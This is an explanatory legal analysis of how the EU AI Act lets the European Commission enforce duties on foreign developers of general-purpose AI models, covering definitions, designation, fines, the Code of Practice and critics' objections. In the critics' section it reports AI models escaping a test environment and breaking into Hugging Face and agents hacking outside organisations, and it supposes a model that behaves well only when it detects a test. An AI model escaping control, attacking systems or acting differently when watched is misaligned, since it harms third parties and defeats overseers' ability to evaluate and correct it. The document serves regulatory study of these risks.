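# The EU AI Act's power over foreign general-purpose AI models and the scientific panel's alerts

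## The law, the bodies and what counts as a foreign finding

The Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Part of it sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies in the United States and China make most of the strongest of these models. Much of the testing that finds dangers in them also happens outside the EU, often at bodies that cannot order developers to act. For example, a British government institute might find that a model can break into computer networks and publish the result, but the developer would decide how to respond.

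The European Commission, the EU's executive, has power over developers that sell in Europe. It also has a panel of 60 independent scientists who can send it a formal warning about a model. How those two powers work together determines whether a danger found in London or California can lead to a duty for the developer. That interaction depends on a few definitions, some of them narrower than the everyday meanings of the words.

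### The terms

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the whole Act, gives the wording in force since July 2026. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and this exclusion is one source of the dispute over unreleased models.

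That definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

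The Act also distinguishes AI models from the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. ChatGPT is a system, and the model is the component inside it. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that can go into many aircraft, civilian or military. Most of the Act's duties for systems depend on how the system is used (education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure), while the duties for models depend on what the model can do.

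The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free download can count. These definitions don't depend on where the provider has its headquarters, and Article 2 applies the Act to providers inside and outside the EU alike.

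Systemic risk is the hardest term because it has three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities on record for the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model among these risks.

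The harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk can be foreseeable rather than actual, so test results could count as evidence. But the capability threshold rises as the leading models improve. Read literally, the definition covers only models whose capabilities keep pace with the most advanced ones, so a real danger in a small or ageing model might not be a systemic risk under the Act.

### How a model gets the systemic-risk label

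A fixed threshold partly makes up for that shifting standard. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the Article 51 threshold.

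Training compute is an easily counted proxy for capability, but two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the capability condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that plans a very large training run may know this well before it has anything to sell. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model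 remains classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is the Act's name for the scientific panel's formal warning. This matters most for a model that stays below 10^25 operations and performs like the leaders anyway. Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

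- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it
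- the number of registered end-users

The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations could cover dangers found abroad, because nothing in the annex restricts it to tests that the Commission has run. Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model with systemic risks that nobody has notified if it "becomes aware" of the model, and the article sets no condition on where that awareness comes from. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

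Providers have more duties if their model is classified as carrying systemic risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also test it, including by simulated attack, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Several of the leading Chinese developers release their models openly, so a designation would remove their exemption as well as add these duties.

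### Who does what

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Under Article 3, the Office is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. A binding decision by the Office against a developer is therefore legally the Commission's own.

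In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks whether products on sale are safe) over those systems, including inspections, fines and periodic penalty payments.

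National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems but have a much smaller role in overseeing models. If they think a model itself is the problem, they can ask the Commission to use its powers, provided this is necessary and proportionate for their own work. If they cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because the model's developer will not share information, they can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

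The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office runs its secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote. The Board advises on enforcement, gives the Commission opinions on qualified alerts, and contributes to cooperation with the authorities of countries outside the EU. The AI Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert and consult it before it tests a model, but the Board cannot veto either action.

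On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced the appointment of the scientific panel's 60 members for two-year terms in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 68, the members must be independent of every provider, may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and must make their interests public. Besides sending alerts, they help develop methods for testing models and advise on which models carry systemic risk. Member states can also call on them. The technology news site Verdict reported in its account of the start of enforcement that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become Lead Scientific Adviser.

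Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement against model providers, do not name any foreign institute or give one a formal role. They give firms that build on a model, but not outside testers, an express right to complain about its provider. Testers can still use new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which, according to Verdict, let people report suspected breaches in confidence.

### The dates

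The Act came into force in stages, and the stages are easy to mix up.

- 2 August 2025: the duties of model providers began to apply, along with the chapter that sets up the Board and the scientific panel.
- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus entered into force, three days after its publication. It was the first formal amendment of the Act, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.
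- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the duties of model providers began to apply, including the power to fine.
- 2 August 2027: providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

For a year, the developers had legal duties, but the Commission had no power under the Act to punish breaches. It gained that power in August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) stresses that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

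The Omnibus postponed a large part of the Act, but not the rules on models. The postponement covers high-risk AI systems, whose rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The August 2027 deadline is the most likely to cause trouble. The extra time applies to individual models, so a company can have an older model with a year left to comply and a newer one that has been under the full duties since its release. If a tester abroad finds a danger in the older model before then, its provider can at least argue that the relevant duty is not yet due.

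### Kinds of foreign finding

A foreign finding is evidence from outside the EU's own enforcement that a model is dangerous. The Commission's own evaluation under Article 92, for which it can demand access to the model, is not a foreign finding. The Act's duties apply to the provider's conduct, so a correct finding about a model does not by itself show that the provider broke a rule. The provider may have found the same danger in its own tests, documented it and put adequate safeguards in place.

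Some findings come from government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. They employ specialists in fields like cyberattack and biological weapons, and sometimes test a model before its release. But they usually need the developer's agreement to get that access, and they may publish only a summary of what they know.

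Independent evaluators produce another kind of report. A well-known example is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how long and difficult a task a model can carry out unaided. No government backs these findings, so their weight depends on the method, how much access the evaluator had to the model, and any terms the developer attached to that access.

A developer may also disclose a danger itself. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos, which it described as its most capable system for coding and autonomous tasks. Mondaq relays the claim that even users without formal security training could use it to find vulnerabilities and build working exploits. Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners, citing the risk of misuse. The Act applies most directly to this kind of finding, because the company that discloses it also owes the Act's duties. If its model carries systemic risk, its evaluation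 results belong in the technical documentation that the Commission can request under Article 91. An alarming test result alone does not trigger the duty to report serious incidents, which Article 3 defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

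The last kind is an act of a foreign regulator, such as an investigation, a fine or an order to change a product. It is the only one of the four that can carry legal force, but that force does not extend beyond the regulator's jurisdiction. The regulator also applies a different law from the AI Act. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It could issue an order that binds the developer throughout the United States but rests entirely on misleading advertising and includes no test of the model.

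## The Commission's case: selling in Europe brings a developer under binding rules

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, used the phrase "well equipped" when she defended the Act in October 2026. By then the Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for two months. The legal case for her confidence starts with the duties a developer takes on when it sells a model in the EU, wherever it has its offices. The Commission can demand the developer's documents, test its model and ask it to repair the model or take it off the market, and can fine the developer for each refusal. If that is right, it matters little who first found a danger in a model, or in which country, because the developer is already bound by the duties that the finding concerns.

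*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis in the American law and national security publication Lawfare, describes three escalating powers that start in August 2026. From then, in Lawfare's words, "the office can compel".

### A duty that comes with the sale

The side-by-side wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that the Omnibus did not change the clause that makes a provider's location irrelevant. The EU treats other imports the same way. A toymaker in Shenzhen has to meet EU safety rules for the toys it ships to Europe, but not for the toys it sells at home.

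The clause on models is narrower than the one on AI systems. Under Article 2, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the Act covers a foreign provider of an AI system if people use the system's output in Europe, even without a sale there. No such rule exists for models, so a developer that keeps its model off the EU market does not become a model provider under the Act just because a European reads the model's output. The Commission can act only after the developer sells the model there or releases it there for free in the course of business. Its claim to jurisdiction is then a very ordinary one.

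According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a provider that builds its model into its own AI system and offers that system in the EU has also placed the model on the market. This covers a company that offers Europeans a chatbot but keeps the model on its own servers. A model that the provider uses only in internal processes is exempt if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. The strongest models will usually fail the last condition. The Commission takes this reading from recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, so a provider could still contest it in court.

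### A representative inside the EU

A duty is hard to enforce against a company with no office or staff in the EU. Article 54 partly addresses this (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Before a provider from outside the EU places a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes this as an established pattern in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, among others, already require something similar of foreign businesses.

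The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. When the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must hand over the information that shows compliance. The mandate must allow the Office to deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the Office why.

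This duty to resign could matter for foreign findings. If a British institute reported that a model gives effective help with cyberattacks, while the documentation held by the representative described it as harmless in that respect, the representative would have to consider whether the provider had assessed the risk properly. If it concluded that the provider had not, it would write to the AI Office about both the finding and the suspected breach. Nobody can count on this, since the provider chooses and presumably pays its representative. Article 101 also allows fines only on providers, so the Commission could not use it to fine a representative that ignored the finding.

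### Duties that exist before anyone finds a danger

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which sets out the amended Act's duties for every provider, includes two that strengthen the Commission's case. The provider must keep its technical documentation, including test results, up to date. It must also cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities when they use their powers.

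If an outside test reveals a capability that the documentation omits, the documentation is arguably out of date. The same applies to the information that the provider owes to firms building on its model, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. A foreign finding could therefore oblige a provider to revise its paperwork without the Commission acting, though this is a modest duty that does not make the model safer.

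Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and they must mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

The Commission's best argument is probably that the duty to mitigate applies even without an order, and that a credible report from abroad makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". A company that read a detailed account of how its model helps people break into hospital networks, and did nothing, would struggle to show that it had not been negligent.

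Article 55 sets an aim but does not specify which safeguards a provider must use to meet it. Competent engineers could disagree about whether a filter on dangerous requests is enough or the company has to retrain the model. Until somebody settles that question for a given model, the provider can claim that it already complies.

The exemption for openly published models is narrow. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbade commercial use would probably not qualify. An exempt developer must still cooperate with the authorities, according to a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). It needs an authorised representative in the EU only if its model carries systemic risk, so designating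 a leading open model as a systemic risk would also oblige its Chinese developer to appoint one.

### Requests for documents and access to the model

*Article 88* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the Commission exclusive authority, so a developer gains nothing by putting its European office in a lenient member state. The law firm CMS adds that Article 89 allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions", so it is not limited to the measures that national authorities have under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on product checks.

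Enforcement will usually begin with a request for information. Under Article 91 (European Commission's *Article 91*), the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation without suspecting a breach, and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its tasks. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the provider about fines.

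Under Article 91, the Commission "may request" information and the provider "shall supply" it, so only the Commission has a choice. A provider that fails to comply, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine under Article 101. Stan stresses that a refusal is enough for a fine. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke another rule. Lawyers writing on Mondaq contrast this with the rules for AI systems, which let the AI Office send a simple request that the company need not answer. Article 91 has no such optional request, and the requests the Office sent to model providers in late August 2026 were formal.

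If a London institute found that a model could attack computer networks, the Commission could write to the provider the same week and ask for its internal tests of that ability. The Commission would not yet have to show that the institute's finding was correct.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Commission's AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model directly. The office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular following a qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" mean that other events, such as a foreign finding, could also prompt an investigation of systemic risk. The office does not have to request information under Article 91 before starting one.

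This article, too, uses the word "request" when the Commission seeks access. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article states the obligation more directly: "Providers must comply with these requests or face fines." The summary has no legal force, but Article 101 lists failure to give access among the grounds for a fine.

The access can go deep. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for these cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It asks for access by a formal decision, which sets out the technical means and the deadline and can even specify how quickly the model has to respond. It can ask for:

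- the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its source code
- the computers that host the model
- the means to inspect and alter the system's state while the model is running
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and train the model to pass them.

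The Commission may hire outside experts to do the testing, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for candidates. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's objection includes proof that "manifestly and unequivocally" shows the expert does not meet the criteria.

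CMS still thinks the AI Office lacks investigative powers like those the Commission has under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms. That is partly true, because Articles 91 to 93 don't let the Office enter a provider's offices or question its staff. But as the lawyers on Mondaq point out, the Office does have both powers over the AI systems it supervises, so it could use them on a product such as ChatGPT and learn something about the model inside. Neither power would help much when the staff and servers are in California.

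### Why a "request" for measures binds

The power to demand changes has mild wording as well. Under Article 93, as the European Commission's *Article 93* gives it, the Commission "may request" measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The provider may have to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- mitigate a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it
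- restrict the availability of the model, withdraw it or recall it

A provider that declines the Commission's request risks a fine, even though the word "request" suggests it is free to refuse. *Article 101* of the AI Act lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but that is not difficult when the provider has received the request and chosen not to act on it.

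Many providers may prefer to negotiate. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests a measure, and a provider whose model carries systemic risk can use it to offer safeguards. The Commission can then make the offer binding by decision and declare the matter closed. If it had opened proceedings for a fine, it can reopen them when the provider breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly. Negotiation may be the most realistic way to turn a finding from abroad into a specific duty. The provider avoids a formal finding of fault, and the Commission gets a safeguard it can enforce without first proving a breach.

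Article 93 leaves a provider's lawyers some grounds for objection. It mentions measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission therefore has to rely on its own evaluation to request safeguards against a systemic risk. Even a convincing report from a foreign institute would not be enough by itself, though it could justify an evaluation, which could then justify the request.

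The Act sets no such condition for withdrawal. On a literal reading, the Commission needs its own test results to ask for a better filter but not to ask a company to take the whole model off the market. A court would probably not accept that reading, and could use the words "necessary and appropriate" to require strong evidence for a withdrawal. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes it back from the organisations using it or disables it. Presumably the words mean something similar for models.

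The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including measures that keep a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also have made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds up on a first look at the evidence.

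Interim measures are the Commission's best answer to the objection that its evaluations will come too late, but they may also be the answer most open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention them, and the Commission adopted the implementing regulation under provisions on the arrangements for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that the Commission cannot give itself a new power this way. Article 101 also does not expressly list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base any fine on the underlying infringement.

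### How large the fine can be

Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the cap is €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could have to pay up to 15% of its turnover.

The fine is a strong threat to foreign companies largely because it is based on worldwide turnover. If the developer with €20 billion in turnover made only €2 billion of it in Europe, the maximum fine would equal 30% of its European sales. The developer might still prefer to pay, but leaving the EU would cost it the full €2 billion in sales every year.

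Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the cap as a share of the whole corporate group's turnover. A provider could dispute this, because Article 101 says "their annual total worldwide turnover" and does not mention a group. For an AI laboratory with €300 million of its own turnover, inside a group with €100 billion, the cap is €15 million on the laboratory's figures and €3 billion on the group's.

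Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of turnover for providers of general-purpose models, and €35 million or 7% for companies that engage in prohibited AI practices. Some press reports wrongly apply the 7% cap to general-purpose models. For the developer with €20 billion in turnover, that error would raise the maximum fine from €600 million to €1.4 billion.

The actual fine may be much lower, since the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the sum proportionate. It is also unclear whether the Commission can charge a provider for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in passing, but its opening words give the Commission only the power to fine. If the Commission cannot impose daily payments, a rich company could pay a fine and keep refusing to comply for a while. The Commission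 would then have to fine it again, and the article does not specify how.

### Hearings and court review

Springlex's *Article 94* gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally hear the company first, with at least ten working days to respond, but it can act before the hearing if the matter is urgent. These safeguards also matter to the Commission, because a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine that ignored the company's right to defend itself.

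Fines have a fuller procedure. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, without their confidential parts. Its outside lawyers and experts can see more of the file under confidentiality terms, but not the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. A foreign institute that volunteers documents for such a case agrees that the provider's side may get access to them.

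The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, so a provider can't expect to avoid a fine by stalling for a year or two. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fines. It can cancel, reduce or increase them, so a company that appeals risks a larger fine. Under the EU treaties, a legal challenge does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it.

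### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are general, and the Code of Practice turns them into concrete steps. A commentary on Mondaq describes the Code's three chapters. Any provider can use the transparency and copyright chapters, while the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A signatory to that chapter writes down how it will manage systemic risks and reviews the document at least once a year. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days.

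Several of the commitments would make a foreign finding hard to ignore. Signatories agree to examine external sources to identify risks, and to use literature reviews and interviews to analyse those risks. They also agree to look for serious incidents and near misses in sources such as research papers. These searches should find a published report from a government institute.

The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment using the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, and takes account of general principles of EU law such as proportionality. Although the Code is voluntary, a signatory should expect the AI Office to read its commitments just as closely.

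In return, a signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical specification that will then serve that purpose. The Commission must also take the signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not guarantee compliance, as Mondaq notes. A company could follow the whole Code and still fall short of the Act.

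The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies can join later, so the list may have grown since.

Refusing to sign the Code is lawful and carries no fine. But Article 53 requires a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether those means are good enough. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI for the models it places on the EU market, and the Commission can demand its documents, test its models and fine it under the same articles.

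## The doubters' cases: limited reach, weak checks and excessive reach

The Commission's case has critics on opposite sides. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model its developer never sells. Safety campaigners and some members of the European Parliament want the Act enforced, but doubt that the Commission will do so or that it can check what developers tell it. American officials and several developers complain that the EU already has too much power over products made elsewhere. These critics are unlikely to agree on a reform, but each group has a reason to think that a danger found abroad won't or shouldn't lead to a duty under the Act.

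### Models that never go on sale

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. No European customer could buy that model, so if the Act's duties begin with a sale, OpenAI may have had no duties under the Act for it.

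This doubt arises because the Act regulates AI "through a product-safety lens", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). Product-safety law can usually leave prototypes alone, because a car that stays on the test track can't hit anyone on the road. But an AI model can do damage before its release if it gains access to the internet. Developers may also run their internal models with fewer safeguards than customers get, and give them access to the company's own infrastructure. Outsiders see little of this because an internal model has no customers to report problems.

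On the doubters' reading, a foreign finding that stops a model's release can also put the model beyond the Commission's reach. Suppose a British institute tests a model before release and finds that it can break into computer networks. The developer cancels the release but keeps using the model every day to write its own software. The model is still dangerous, but the Commission would have no power over it because the developer decided not to sell it. Selling an older model in Europe wouldn't change this, because the duties attach to each model separately.

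In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would apply to internal use, and then the objections to them. The objections are that the Act requires a market and excludes scientific research and work done before release. A developer's lawyers would presumably argue that everything the company did with an unreleased model was research.

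Bastians and Herbosch (2026) have a narrower doubt in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. They think that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the July attack, but another developer with a different incident might conclude that it had nothing to report.

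Andrš disagrees and warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house. She explains that the question is becoming more pressing because developers increasingly use AI in the research behind the next AI, and much of that work happens inside the company. A developer might one day keep its strongest model for itself and sell only weaker ones. By October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The investigation raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

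### Self-declared facts and optional steps

Other critics accept that the Act reaches far enough on paper. In November 2026, three AI safety policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026 because the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, became dangerous at cyberattack, and because AI systems out of their developers' control attacked European computer systems.

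The signatories' first demand is full enforcement of the Act and the Code of Practice. The Commission had already asked developers for information about the incidents. The signatories want it to use all its other powers under the Act too, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

They ask for this because the Commission, unlike the provider, can choose whether to take each step. After a British report on a dangerous model, the Commission could therefore write to the provider in California, receive a reply and take no further action, without anyone having broken the law.

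The signatories also argue that the Act's hardest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Their second demand is therefore that the EU build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for computing power and test results. A provider counts its own training operations, runs its own safety tests and documents both. It is also the first to know about most incidents. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 training operations avoids the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, while one that reports 1.1 × 10^25 does not. An outsider estimating the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run would struggle to tell the two apart.

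The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A foreign institute could help by independently checking a developer's claims, but someone in Brussels would still need to judge whether the institute's tests were sound. Otherwise the Commission would be choosing between two reports it couldn't check.

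The third demand goes beyond the Act. The signatories ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Depending on its powers, the board might provide an official channel for sending findings from one country to regulators in others, which the Act does not. The signatories also argue that all these measures would benefit European companies.

Doubts about the Commission's will predate the letter. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, Benifei and Artigas (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, urged the Commission to reject any Code that failed to protect society against systemic risks. Brando Benifei had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas had led the negotiations for the member states. Both were already worried that the Code would be weaker than the Act.

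Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes their warning that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which the campaigners could easily take as a sign that it would keep talking instead of imposing penalties.

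Some of their suspicion comes from the Omnibus. *L'UE a mis en œuvre de nouveaux pouvoirs*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, describes the delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as a concession to pressure from technology companies and to geopolitics. The dates for the rules on models did not change, but a Commission that gave way on one part of the Act might give way on another. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

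### Zenner's worry about the panel

The scientific panel could make up for some of the missing expertise if its members have it. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, was not sure they would. He wrote in a personal capacity, seven months before the Commission announced the appointments. Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission needed the member states' approval for the panel's rules, and that the states used this to get national quotas. Each member state would have at least one expert on the panel, and 80% of the members, or 48 of the 60, had to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

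The national places for the 27 member states could alone take up 45% of the panel. Only 12 seats remained for the rest of the world, including Britain and the United States, where many of the people who test the strongest models work.

Zenner questioned whether it was realistic to expect countries as small as Malta or Cyprus to have a specialist in such a young field. Under the rules, the Commission had to take a country's expert only if a candidate met the criteria and the panel could still cover the relevant areas of expertise. He wanted the Commission to use this exception and to treat governments' recommendations with some scepticism. In his experience, earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists who were closer to public policy than to the technology, and their results had been mixed.

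He would have chosen people with a record of uncovering models' capabilities and risks while working outside the companies that build them. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties, and feared "a panel of retirees" with no part in current research. He worried less about ties to industry, as long as a decent number of members had none and the group as a whole was impartial.

A panel of generalists could have serious trouble judging foreign findings. Suppose an American evaluator reports that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Before the panel could responsibly issue a warning, some of its members would need to understand how the evaluator established this and what else could explain the result. A panel without such members might miss the report, hesitate to rely on it, or issue a warning based on a badly designed test.

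### Too much power over other countries' products

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. His European examples were the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, but the complaint applies at least as well to the AI Act, which lets the Commission fine an American developer based on its worldwide turnover.

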